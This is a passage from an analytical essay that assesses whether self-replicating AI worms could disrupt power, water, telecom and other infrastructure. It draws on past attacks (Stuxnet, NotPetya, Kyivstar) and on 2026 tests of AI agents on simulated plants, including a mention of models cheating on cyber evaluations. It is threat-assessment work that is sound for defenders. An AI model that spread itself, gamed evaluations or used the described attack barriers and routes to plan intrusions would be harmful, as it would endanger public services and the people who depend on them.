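Engineers usually describe an industrial network as a stack of levels, with the office network at the top. Below it, many plants have a buffer zone where the office and control networks can exchange data, such as production figures, without connecting directly. The next level down contains the control-room computers, which operators use to watch tank levels and change settings. Those computers send instructions to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that each run one part of the process by operating pumps, valves and breakers.

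A well-run plant segments its networks, allowing only a few connections across each boundary. Some plants also use one-way gateways, hardware that lets readings out but cannot carry anything in. An intruder needs a route that the plant's operators permit or have forgotten about, like the consultant's line that let the Slammer worm into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

Segmentation is an extra obstacle for self-replicating AI because it can separate the agent from its model. If the model runs on an office server, every command to the plant has to cross the boundary, and closing the route stops the agent from acting there. To run its model inside the plant network, a worm with a 27B model would have to copy at least 13.5 GB across a link that normally carries small readings. It would then need a machine with enough memory, and control-room computers are often old and may not have it.

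Most offices use one of a few operating systems, so a single flaw can give access to many machines, whereas PLCs come from many manufacturers, run their own software and often stay in service for decades. A typical PLC has a few megabytes of working memory or less, about a thousandth of what a 9B model needs, so an agent could send commands to it but not run on it. Many older PLCs accept any valid command without checking who sent it, which helps an intruder.

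The same output from identical PLCs might start a pump at one waterworks and open a drain at another. To cause a particular effect, an intruder has to know which signal belongs to which machine, what normal readings look like and how the staff will react. That information comes from drawings, configuration files and the people who work there.

Plants with dangerous processes also have safety systems with their own sensors and controllers, which stop the process if pressure or temperature passes a limit. Power grids have protective relays that disconnect a line before a fault damages it. Some protection involves no computer, such as a relief valve that the pressure pushes open. These systems make destruction much harder than disruption. They do little to prevent disruption because the safe state is usually "off", so an intruder who only wants to stop a plant may succeed by triggering them.

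The last obstacle is the staff, who can often disconnect the computers and run the plant by hand. At a water utility, a full water tower gives them some hours to do this. If the utility still has enough people who know how to run it manually, they can make an outage much shorter, though they can't prevent one.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best precedent for the claim because it copied itself and got past most of these obstacles. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, about 60% of them in Iran. The worm could spread on USB sticks, which took it into places with no internet connection.

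Stuxnet interfered only with controllers whose attached equipment matched that of the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The oil company Chevron found the worm in its own systems and reported no damage. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm probably ruined about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months.

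That precision took years to develop. Symantec traced work on the earliest known version back to 2005. Researchers and journalists widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, and the New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it on centrifuges like Iran's. The makers had to know how the machines at Natanz were arranged and how to make them fail without alerting the operators.

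Stuxnet proves that self-copying software can cross into an isolated plant and break equipment. It is poor evidence that a worm could do so at many plants, because spreading widely requires software that works at many sites, while precise damage requires software tailored to one. Copying Stuxnet to another site took almost no effort, but everything its makers had learned about Natanz was useless at Chevron, which it also infected. The number of plants they could damage depended on how many they had studied, not on how many computers they infected.

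Spreading also makes a worm more likely to be discovered. As an invented example, suppose each infected site has a 1% chance per month of noticing the worm and warning everyone else. The worm would have a 94% chance of staying secret for six months if it infected one site (0.99⁶), but only about a 0.2% chance if it infected 100 (0.99⁶⁰⁰). A small Belarusian security company found Stuxnet in June 2010 while examining a customer's computers in Iran, and within months researchers around the world were analyzing it.

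A builder could have the worm do something crude wherever it lands, such as switching off whatever it finds. That requires less knowledge of each plant, but staff notice this kind of attack at once, and manual operation handles it better than other kinds.

### Attacks on power, heat and a safety system

None of the other well-known attacks on industrial controls used a worm to reach the equipment.

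| Attack | Effect on the public | Duration | How operators recovered | Did it spread by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | None | Damage over many months | Replaced centrifuges | Yes |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | 1 to 6 hours | Closed breakers by hand | No |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Loss of about a fifth of the city's power | A little over an hour | Switched equipment by hand | No |
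| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | None; the plant shut down twice | No public outage | Restarted the plant | No |
| Lviv, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating | Nearly two days | Repaired the heating controls | No |
| Poland, December 2025 | None | No public outage | Repaired or replaced controllers | No |

In the 2015 attack, intruders spent at least six months inside the networks of three regional Ukrainian power companies. On 23 December they opened breakers remotely, one after another, while the operators watched. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies restored power the same day, but they ran parts of their networks without automation for months.

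A year later, attackers used a program that could send commands to breakers on its own. Of the Ukrainian attacks, this was the closest to an automated one, and it caused the shorter of the two outages. Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had probably also wanted to cause physical damage when the power was restored. They tried to disable protective equipment for this purpose but failed because of mistakes in their software, so automating the commands did not make up for gaps in their understanding of the equipment.

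Attackers used a program called Triton to tamper with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Disabling such a system might allow a later process failure to cause an explosion. But the attackers' errors triggered the safety system, which shut down the plant in June 2017 and again in August. Nobody was hurt. The security company FireEye investigated and found that the intruders had been in the network for almost a year before they reached the computer that programs the safety system. The US government later blamed a Russian state research institute.

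The Lviv attack affected fewer people than either Ukrainian power cut but lasted much longer. The intruders tampered with a municipal company's heating controls, leaving residents without heat in freezing weather. Dragos found signs that they had first got in about nine months earlier. Heating was harder to restore than electricity had been in 2015, which shows that manual operation helps much more in some systems than in others.

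The broadest attack was in Poland on 29 December 2025, when attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, reported that the attackers damaged controllers at the wind and solar farms and cut the grid operator's link to those sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating. At the heat and power plant, security software stopped a program meant to wipe the computers, and customers kept their heating.

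The attack in Poland is the best evidence here that an attacker can damage controls at many sites in one day without a worm. It also shows that damaging controllers may not interrupt service, since a wind farm can keep producing power after it loses contact with the control centre. The result could have been much worse if the heat plant had also gone down in cold weather.

These cases might understate the threat, because a state with access to a foreign grid may be saving that access for a war. The war in Ukraine partly addresses this concern. Russia has had strong reason to cut the power there since 2022, but its missiles and drones have caused much longer blackouts than its hackers have.

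### Small utilities on the open internet

Much of this reasoning applies only to utilities that keep their controls behind an office network. Some small utilities have connected their controllers directly to the internet, occasionally with the factory password still set, so an intruder can reach them without crossing an office network.

In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The utility's crew switched to manual operation, and no customer lost water. The same campaign hit a small water scheme in County Mayo, Ireland, where about 180 homes went without water for two days. Neither attack required much knowledge of the system it hit.

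Such attacks became more frequent during the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran. In April, six federal agencies warned that Iran-affiliated groups had been compromising exposed controllers at water, energy and local government facilities since at least March (CSO Online, *Iran‑linked PLC attacks cause real‑world disruption at critical US infra sites*, 2026). In July, attackers hit the operational technology of about 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement (TechRadar, *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*).

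Sources differ on how many states the wider wave of attacks on water utilities reached. Drives & Controls (2026), a trade magazine, mentions at least seven, while OffSec's *What the Recent Water Systems Cyber Attacks Reveal About Critical Infrastructure Security* (2026) refers to Minnesota and a dozen others. OffSec, which trains security staff, stresses that the attackers used familiar methods.

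This is serious evidence that interfering with a water system does not take a state with years to prepare. AI may make the threat worse. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large AI developers, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that he expects automation to make small operators with weak defences worth attacking. Guan and colleagues expect the same.

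The harm at any one site is usually small. Most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 3,300 people. If all 30 of the Minnesota systems had failed, and each had served a hypothetical 3,000 people, 90,000 people would have lost water, fewer than half as many as the customers who lost power in Ukraine in 2015. A large city's system has more staff and usually better network segmentation.

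An attacker also gains little from self-replicating AI when controllers are exposed to the open internet, because a single computer can already reach them. A worm is useful when an attacker has to pass through one machine to reach the next.

### The American warning of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 the NSA (2026) and other US agencies announced a warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). It is alarming, but for different reasons than many people thought. They took it as proof that AI malware was already attacking power and water plants, and TechRadar's headline referred to AI-generated malware hitting American infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale".

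According to the agencies, unnamed actors search the internet for poorly protected controllers and use AI to write scripts that exploit known flaws in them. The scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The most targeted sectors are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

The advisory reports no damage but lists disruption, safety incidents and broken equipment as possible consequences. It calls the activity "reconnaissance and capability development". The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also describes it as mainly scouting and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The actors did change data on some controllers, possibly to test what they could do, and the agencies think they are preparing for disruption later.

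AI served as a programmer's assistant. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA describe people who collect public information and have AI turn it into working code, whereas TechRadar wrote of AI systems that could chain exploits together to take control of PLCs. The agencies' account includes no software that copies itself and no agent that chooses its own targets. The agencies do judge that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" such scripts require. They don't measure the reduction, but they have seen the scripts, and their judgement agrees with the laboratory results.

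The agencies mostly repeat old advice, telling owners to list every controller, take it off the internet, install patches, restrict access and watch for unusual commands. They add that some owners may not realise they are exposed, because a contractor set up the remote access. On the question of deliberate release, the warning is good evidence that someone wants to disrupt these services and is using AI to prepare, but it doesn't establish whether an agent could carry out the attack alone.

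### AI agents on simulated plants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete it when AISI tested the model in the spring of 2026, and no other model had completed it by then, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

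Within weeks, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and a 32-step office network in six of ten. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI describes both test ranges as small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to the network. The result shows that an AI can carry out an industrial attack from beginning to end, but it is little evidence of how an AI would perform against a plant where somebody is watching for intruders.

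AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", tests attacks on an office network. It simulates the network of a fictional research company and, despite its name, includes no power plant. The institute built it with outside specialists, protected it much better than its earlier ranges, and planted no route for the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

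The earlier agents in *AgentCyberRange* struggled with long sequences of actions after the first break-in, but the Astra models completed a long sequence and worked out new techniques as they went. A utility can no longer assume that careful configuration alone would keep out the best agents.

These results have substantial caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on individual machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the range's router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer servers, so nobody has yet seen them complete that step. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to check how a model solved any range before trusting its score.

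Two other tests involved industrial systems directly. In one, the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised machine at the network's edge, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when something blocked them, and they moved physical equipment they had not seen before.

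This is the most direct evidence that unfamiliar equipment no longer stops the best models, but it shows much less than the attack on Natanz required. Making a machine move shows control of that machine. To cause a serious outage, an attacker must also choose the right machine and keep the staff and safety systems from undoing the change.

The security company Frenos tested planning by giving ten models information about industrial targets and asking them to assemble complete attack plans, in 2,520 attempts. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models succeeded about 90% of the time, but three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. General capability evidently doesn't guarantee skill at this task. The best open-weight model, from outside the United States, succeeded 36.2% of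 the time, and the best American open-weight model succeeded 5.2% of the time.

Frenos used a simple set-up, which its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks held the models back. But the models received target information that a real attacker would have to collect, and a plan that looks right may fail on the actual equipment. Booz Allen and Frenos sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in the threat, though the AISI results are consistent with theirs.

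*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities and other industries use. This is weaker evidence about what a worm could do, because a worm would have to carry out the whole attack without a human.

### Whether a worm could carry that ability

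The models that did best in these tests are far too large for a worm to carry, and most are hosted. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

If the gap held, an open-weight model would match the Cooling Tower result between September and December 2026. AISI cautions against this extrapolation because its measurements do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made. The measurements also come from ranges without active defenders. Even so, a rogue actor may already or soon have an open-weight model that can complete a simple industrial attack in a laboratory.

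Such a model would need a powerful server. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. At the 0.39 tokens per second that Zhou and Freeman measured on 15 linked television boxes, generating that many would take nearly six years. Most of an agent's tokens are text it reads, which it processes faster than it generates text, but even at three times the measured speed the run would take about two years. A worm running on household devices could spread to many of them but still lack the computing power to work through one well-built network.

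A worm running on captured servers would do better. But the plant rarely has hardware that can run the model, so the model would have to control the attack from outside, through whatever connection the plant's segmentation leaves open. Defenders could stop the attack on the equipment by closing that connection, even if copies survived throughout the office network.

### Does AI now supply the plant knowledge?

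Attackers who reach a plant have long needed to understand its machinery to damage it. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that only a handful reached the machinery, and that the difference was "whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it". In one of these attacks, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the old ones.

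Some groups divide the work. Dragos found that one group specialises in getting in and then hands the network to another with industrial expertise, which has cut the time from break-in to possible disruption from weeks to days, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Groups also steal configuration files and alarm data to learn how a process works. The SANS Institute's *What the Dragos Year in Review Revealed About Adversary Intent* similarly reports that attackers often prepare for months before they act.

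AI can do part of the expert's job. Models have learned from a vast amount of technical text, so they can explain what a controller does, read an unfamiliar configuration and write code for the controller. This helps defenders too. In Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, much faster than they otherwise could have, to find weaknesses before an attacker did.

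An unidentified intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026, including the Monterrey region's water utility. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the models helped with scouting, writing tools, attacking passwords and moving through the office systems. These tasks can help an intruder reach a plant's controls, but they fall far short of operating them.

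Knowledge of the individual plant remains scarce. A model may be able to describe a chlorine pump but not identify which of forty unlabelled signals belongs to the one at a particular waterworks. An AI agent might work that out from files stored at the plant. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, had to put everything they knew about Natanz into the worm before releasing it. If an agent could study each plant after arriving, the number of plants it could damage would no longer depend on how many its makers had studied.

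A working plant is a bad place to learn by trial and error, however. The Toronto worm could try again after a failed attack, but a wrong command to a pump may set off an alarm, trip a safety system or send the staff to the manual controls. If an attack depends on ten correct guesses about a plant, and the agent gets each right 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per guess, the chance is 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why reliability matters more here than on an office network, and why the attackers behind Triton could spend so long inside a plant and still give themselves away.

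A failed attempt can also do harm. Sabin points out that industrial systems are sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. An agent that is only probing a process might therefore stop it by accident. The rogue actor would then cause an outage without choosing when it happened or how much it affected.

The limiting factor in deliberately controlling a plant is shifting from general knowledge of industrial equipment to reliability at one particular plant. The best hosted models have made impressive progress on general knowledge, but their reliability remains largely untested against alert staff and working safety systems. Self-replication helps with neither, because running thousands of copies elsewhere does not help an agent identify the pumps at that plant, and it gives defenders thousands more chances to discover the attack before the agent has identified them.

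## Disrupting services without reaching the controls

A worm can stop a service without sending commands to equipment such as pumps or circuit breakers. It can disable a company's office computers, which may leave the company unable to operate. It can take down a telephone or internet network, where the computers themselves provide the service. It can also capture many household devices and use them at the same moment to flood a website with traffic or, in theory, upset the balance of a power grid. Any of these would satisfy premise 4 if the harm were serious enough, and all except the power grid attack have already happened without AI.

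### WannaCry and the hospitals

The US National Security Agency spent nearly a year developing the exploit that WannaCry used, according to press reports that Halstead and Righetti cite. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the month before the exploit leaked, and WannaCry appeared on 12 May. It spread without anyone having to open an attachment and infected some 230,000 computers within about seven hours. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea.

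Halstead and Righetti estimate that the number of machines infected by the worm doubled about every 1.2 hours. At that rate, it would have taken 21 hours to spread from one machine to 230,000, so the worm must have started in many places or spread faster at first.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, then stopped most of the damage by accident. Each copy of WannaCry looked up a meaningless web address and encrypted nothing if the address worked. Hutchins noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it for a small fee. It is unclear why the makers included this check. Hutchins has suggested that the worm escaped before they meant to release it.

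The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) gives the most detailed account of the worm's effect on a public service, the English health service. The worm disrupted work at no fewer than 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Only 34 of them reported that it had locked their devices. The other 46 had few infected machines or none, and lost the use of their computers mainly through their own decisions or their links to others. Many of them switched off email and other systems as a precaution because central advice came too late.

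The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, including operations, and five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere. Staff wrote on paper and used WhatsApp on their own phones. Even so, 20 of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals kept treating emergencies all weekend, and by the following Tuesday only two hospitals were still diverting patients. Hutchins had helped limit the disruption by activating the kill switch on the first evening.

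WannaCry's cost is much less certain. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $1 billion worldwide by scaling up a study that put the cost to English hospitals at £6 million. The British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million, about 15 times as much. Halstead and Righetti also calculated an upper limit of $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. Either total would make WannaCry one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record, but the evidence supports little more than the order of magnitude.

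### NotPetya and the ports

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered companies through tax software widely used in Ukraine, then spread inside their networks with the same leaked exploit and with login details it found on infected machines. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against six members of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya and other attacks.

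About three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, but the worm also spread abroad through foreign companies with offices there. The Danish shipping company Maersk had the tax software on a single computer. Its chief executive said affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, though the company's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July (Los Angeles Times, *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million*, 2017). Terminals in Barcelona, Rotterdam, New York and near Mumbai were also affected (Fortune, 2017). Maersk's ships kept sailing as usual, and business was back to normal after two weeks.

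Maersk recovered partly through luck. Halstead and Righetti recount that an essential backup server in Ghana survived only because of a local power cut shortly before the worm arrived. The company later said the attack cut its profits by $250 million to $300 million, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*.

Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group that had no part in Russia's war against Ukraine, lost the computers it used for heart care, radiology and surgery for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. The U.S. Department of Justice called this a threat to public health.

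Much of the cost fell on companies that NotPetya never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that losses among the victims' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, and that customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. A later version of the study puts direct losses at eight firms at $1.8 billion and their customers' lost revenue at $7.3 billion. Halstead and Righetti use that version for their estimate of roughly $10 billion.

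That total may be too low because it excludes governments and Ukrainian companies, or too high because some of the lost sales presumably went to competitors. Halstead and Righetti estimated only $2.6 billion when they started instead from a Ukrainian minister's claim about the damage to the national economy.

### When a company shuts itself down

On 7 May 2021 an employee in the control room of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a computer. Colonial's pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted office systems, and investigators found no sign that it had reached the pipeline's controls. Colonial shut down the pipeline within about an hour to keep the infection from spreading to the controls. Some news reports said the loss of its billing system also played a part in the decision.

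Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the line on 12 May. By then drivers had rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 filling stations ran out of fuel. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2021) mentions the attack as an example of a several-day halt that caused much longer bottlenecks.

DarkSide's software was not a worm, but a worm could disrupt service in the same way. An intruder who fails to cross from the office network to the controls may still cause an outage if the operator cannot tell how far the intruder has got. Good segmentation helps here too, because a company that trusts the barrier between the two can keep running.

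Some services fail much sooner than others when they lose their office computers. A port needs its computers to know which container goes on which lorry, so it stops almost at once. Electricity supply does not depend on office work from hour to hour. NotPetya infected office computers at Ukrainian power companies, including the one that supplied Kyiv, and the power stayed on. A utility that cannot send bills or order spare parts will eventually have trouble, but it usually has weeks to restore those systems.

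### What an agent would add in the office

AI agents have done better in tests on office networks than on industrial equipment, so they could plausibly make this kind of attack worse. An agent would not depend on a single flaw, as WannaCry did, and many organisations would have other flaws it could use. The National Audit Office reports that none of the 88 English NHS trusts inspected for cybersecurity before the WannaCry attack in May 2017 had passed.

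But an agent could have added little on the networks that NotPetya reached. Halstead and Righetti cite infection rates of 90% at one Ukrainian bank and 70% at the post office. They also point out that a company may have to stop work when a tenth of its computers are infected, so further infections do much less damage. An agent could therefore help a worm get into more organisations, but would add less to the harm at each one.

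An AI worm would also spread more slowly than WannaCry, which infected 230,000 computers in seven hours. The shortest estimated doubling time for a worm running a 9B model on television boxes is 28 hours, and at that rate it would grow by only 19% in seven hours. Captured servers with good GPUs would allow much faster growth, but few offices have them. A worm also doesn't need AI to encrypt or erase files once it controls a machine.

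Someone who wants to cause this kind of harm might therefore do better to have AI help write an ordinary worm, the danger that Halstead and Righetti analyse. An ordinary worm would spread faster than self-replicating AI but would need a powerful exploit for widely used software. Self-replicating AI would have an advantage mainly if no such exploit were available and enough organisations had smaller, different flaws that an agent could find one by one.

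### Telephone and internet networks

The outage at Deutsche Telekom in November 2016 was an accident. During Mirai's second wave, the operator of one botnet tried to infect a new set of home routers. Deutsche Telekom's routers could not run the malware, but many crashed when infected devices contacted them. About 900,000 of the company's 20 million fixed-line customers lost their internet, telephone or television service. Deutsche Telekom filtered the traffic, issued an update and told customers to unplug their routers briefly. Most customers were back online within about two days. A German court convicted a British man over the attack the following year.

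On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers used the management system of a Viasat satellite network to disable tens of thousands of modems. Ukraine's armed forces were among the network's customers. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

The attack also disconnected customers elsewhere in Europe, including the operators of 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany. Enercon, which made the turbines, could no longer monitor or control them remotely, but they kept generating electricity automatically, as the Polish wind farms did in December 2025. Many of the modems could not recover by themselves, so Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements over the following weeks.

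Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, lost its whole network on 12 December 2023. About 24 million mobile customers could not make calls or use the internet. Some air-raid warning systems and card terminals failed, and workers in Lviv had to switch off street lights by hand. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said Russian intruders had been in the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Engineers rebuilt the systems and restored services in stages over eight days.

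Of the attacks described here, the one on Kyivstar comes closest to what people fear from an attack on infrastructure. It cut off an essential service to more than half a country's population at once. The intruders did not need to understand pumps, turbines or safety valves, because a mobile network's core runs largely on servers much like those in an office.

A waterworks can still supply water after disconnecting its pumps from the internet, but a phone company can't disconnect from its customers because the connection is the service. Its equipment has to accept signals from millions of devices it doesn't control, and some of that equipment is in people's homes. Operators separate customers' traffic from the systems that manage the network, which gives some protection. But the management systems still have to reach every part of the network, so damage or a mistake there can affect everybody.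 In July 2022, a faulty change by engineers at Rogers, a Canadian operator, cut off more than 12 million customers and stopped many debit-card payments across the country.

Phone companies also have no equivalent of opening a valve by hand. Most places have more than one network, which limits the harm. Many Kyivstar customers bought SIM cards from its competitors, although the sudden demand strained those networks. A country with a single dominant operator, or several operators that share the same equipment, has fewer alternatives.

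The Deutsche Telekom outage happened because ordinary malware failed, and AI would have added nothing to it. AI might add much more to an attack like the one on Kyivstar, where human intruders spent months on work that agents are learning to do on office networks. AISI's published results come from simulated offices and an industrial plant, so they do not directly measure how well an agent would attack a phone company. Self-replication would matter less than the agent's skill, because an attacker who controls an operator's central systems can already disconnect all its customers, and copies elsewhere would only make early discovery more likely.

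### Floods of traffic

A botnet can also flood an internet service with traffic, as Mirai's operators did to Dyn. Cloudflare (2026) roughly estimates that a flood of 0.1 gigabits per second can overwhelm an ordinary website, one of 100 gigabits per second can take most unprotected data centres offline, and one above 1,000 gigabits per second strains even major internet infrastructure.

The largest distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack that Cloudflare has reported reached 31.4 terabits per second in late 2025, according to the company's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. That is more than four times the size of the record attack Cloudflare blocked in May 2025, and its reports on the first nine months of 2026 give no higher figure. The 31.4-terabit attack came from the Aisuru botnet and targeted a telecommunications company, but TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected*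 says that Cloudflare stopped it without major disruption. Cloudflare's network can handle 500 terabits per second across more than 330 cities, about 16 times the size of the attack. A service without such protection could fail under a tiny fraction of that traffic.

Cloudflare (2026) reports that 96% of the traffic floods it blocked in the third quarter of 2026 ended in under ten minutes, and that some record-breaking ones lasted only 35 seconds. But it warns that unstable routes and overloaded programs may take hours or days to recover, even after a brief flood. A flood against a water or power company's website stops customers from reading their bills online, but it does not interrupt their supply.

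Cloudflare counted 130 floods above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that police action against four large botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, may explain the fall, but the police acted early in the year, before the number rose. Other botnets may have grown for a while before they too declined. New variants keep appearing, so police action evidently reduces the problem without ending it.

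AI would add little to floods, because sending traffic takes no judgement. Self-replication might even hinder a flood, because the two would compete for bandwidth. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimates that the Aisuru botnet had one to four million devices. If all of them had taken part in the record flood, each would have sent 8 to 31 megabits per second on average. That would fill many home connections, leaving no room to send an AI model's weights to another device.

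An AI agent could find ways into devices that ordinary malware cannot open, which would raise the limit on how large a botnet could grow. But human operators have already built botnets of millions of devices without AI agents. For now, a shortage of badly protected devices does not seem to limit these botnets.

### Household appliances and the power grid

Power stations must always produce as much electricity as customers are using. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators across the grid slow down slightly, and the frequency of the current falls. Reserve power normally corrects this within seconds or minutes. If the frequency keeps falling, protective relays disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, a process called load shedding.

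*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) argued that someone could upset this balance with captured household appliances. Air conditioners and water heaters use a lot of electricity, and more and more of them connect to the internet. If a botnet switched on enough of them at once, the surge in demand might overload the grid and cause rolling blackouts, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's summary. Mirai inspired the research. The attack would bypass the barriers at power plants because the attacker would never enter a power company's network.

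Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) responded to this idea in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a large North American regional grid, including the protective equipment that reacts when a grid is in trouble. In their simulations, such attacks could split the grid into separate parts or cause load shedding, but the protective equipment prevented a complete blackout in a wide variety of attacks.

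Load shedding, which disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, still causes an outage. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost several sources of power within moments of a lightning strike, and relays disconnected about a million customers. All had electricity again within 45 minutes, though some trains were stuck for hours. This was not a cyberattack, but it shows that when the protections work, a sudden loss of power can cause a short, widespread disruption instead of a long collapse.

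Protections can also fail. Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power on 28 April 2025, and restoring it took until the next morning. Investigators found no cyberattack and blamed a chain of excessive voltages. That is a different problem from a surge in demand, so the blackout is weak evidence about whether appliances could defeat the protections.

In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) found that an attacker with detailed knowledge of the grid and its current condition could do more harm than the earlier simulations had suggested, and they proposed defences. All three studies rely on simulations, and nobody is known to have carried out such an attack. Huang and colleagues make the stronger case about crude attacks by someone who knows little about the grid. It is less clear who is right about a well-informed attacker, but that attacker would need much of the specialist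 knowledge that indirect attacks otherwise don't require.

The largest known botnets would be of little use for this because they consist mainly of television boxes, cameras and routers, which draw very little power. A rogue actor would need to control a large number of heaters, air conditioners or car chargers in the same region. These appliances rarely have enough memory to run a model, so an agent would have to run elsewhere and could not copy itself onto them. An ordinary program is enough to switch an appliance on. AI could help someone understand how a grid behaves, but the model could run on one computer and would not have to replicate.

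## Finding and removing such software once it spreads

Premise 5 holds if self-replicating AI lasts long enough to do serious harm before defenders remove it. The time it needs depends on the target. A worm that only wipes office computers might need a few days, but the intruders who attacked Kyivstar and the heating in Lviv had been inside those networks for months.

### The argument that there is no off switch

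Some people doubt that anyone could shut down self-replicating AI, because it would need no central server, its copies would sit in many countries, and it would look for a new way in whenever its targets patched a flaw.

The point about servers only partly applies to the worms built so far. Switching off the GPUs that the Toronto worm's copies shared would have stopped them all. A real version would also depend on the few captured machines powerful enough to run the model. A worm whose copies each run their own model avoids this weakness, but it can use far fewer machines.

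Police work more slowly when copies spread across borders, but a power company only has to keep the software off its own network, which requires no foreign warrant. Copies left running abroad can attack the company again.

Defenders can also end an outbreak without an off switch if they remove the worm from machines faster than it infects new ones. In the growth equation, if the number of infected machines doubles in time T when nobody removes the worm, it shrinks once the average machine stays infected for less than T/ln 2, or about 1.44T. An outbreak of a 9B model on television boxes, with an estimated doubling time of 28 to 51 hours, would shrink if owners cleaned each box within 40 to 74 hours on average. At the pace of Palisade's four-country chain, defenders would have to clean each machine within about 78 minutes on average.

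### What companies notice and homes do not

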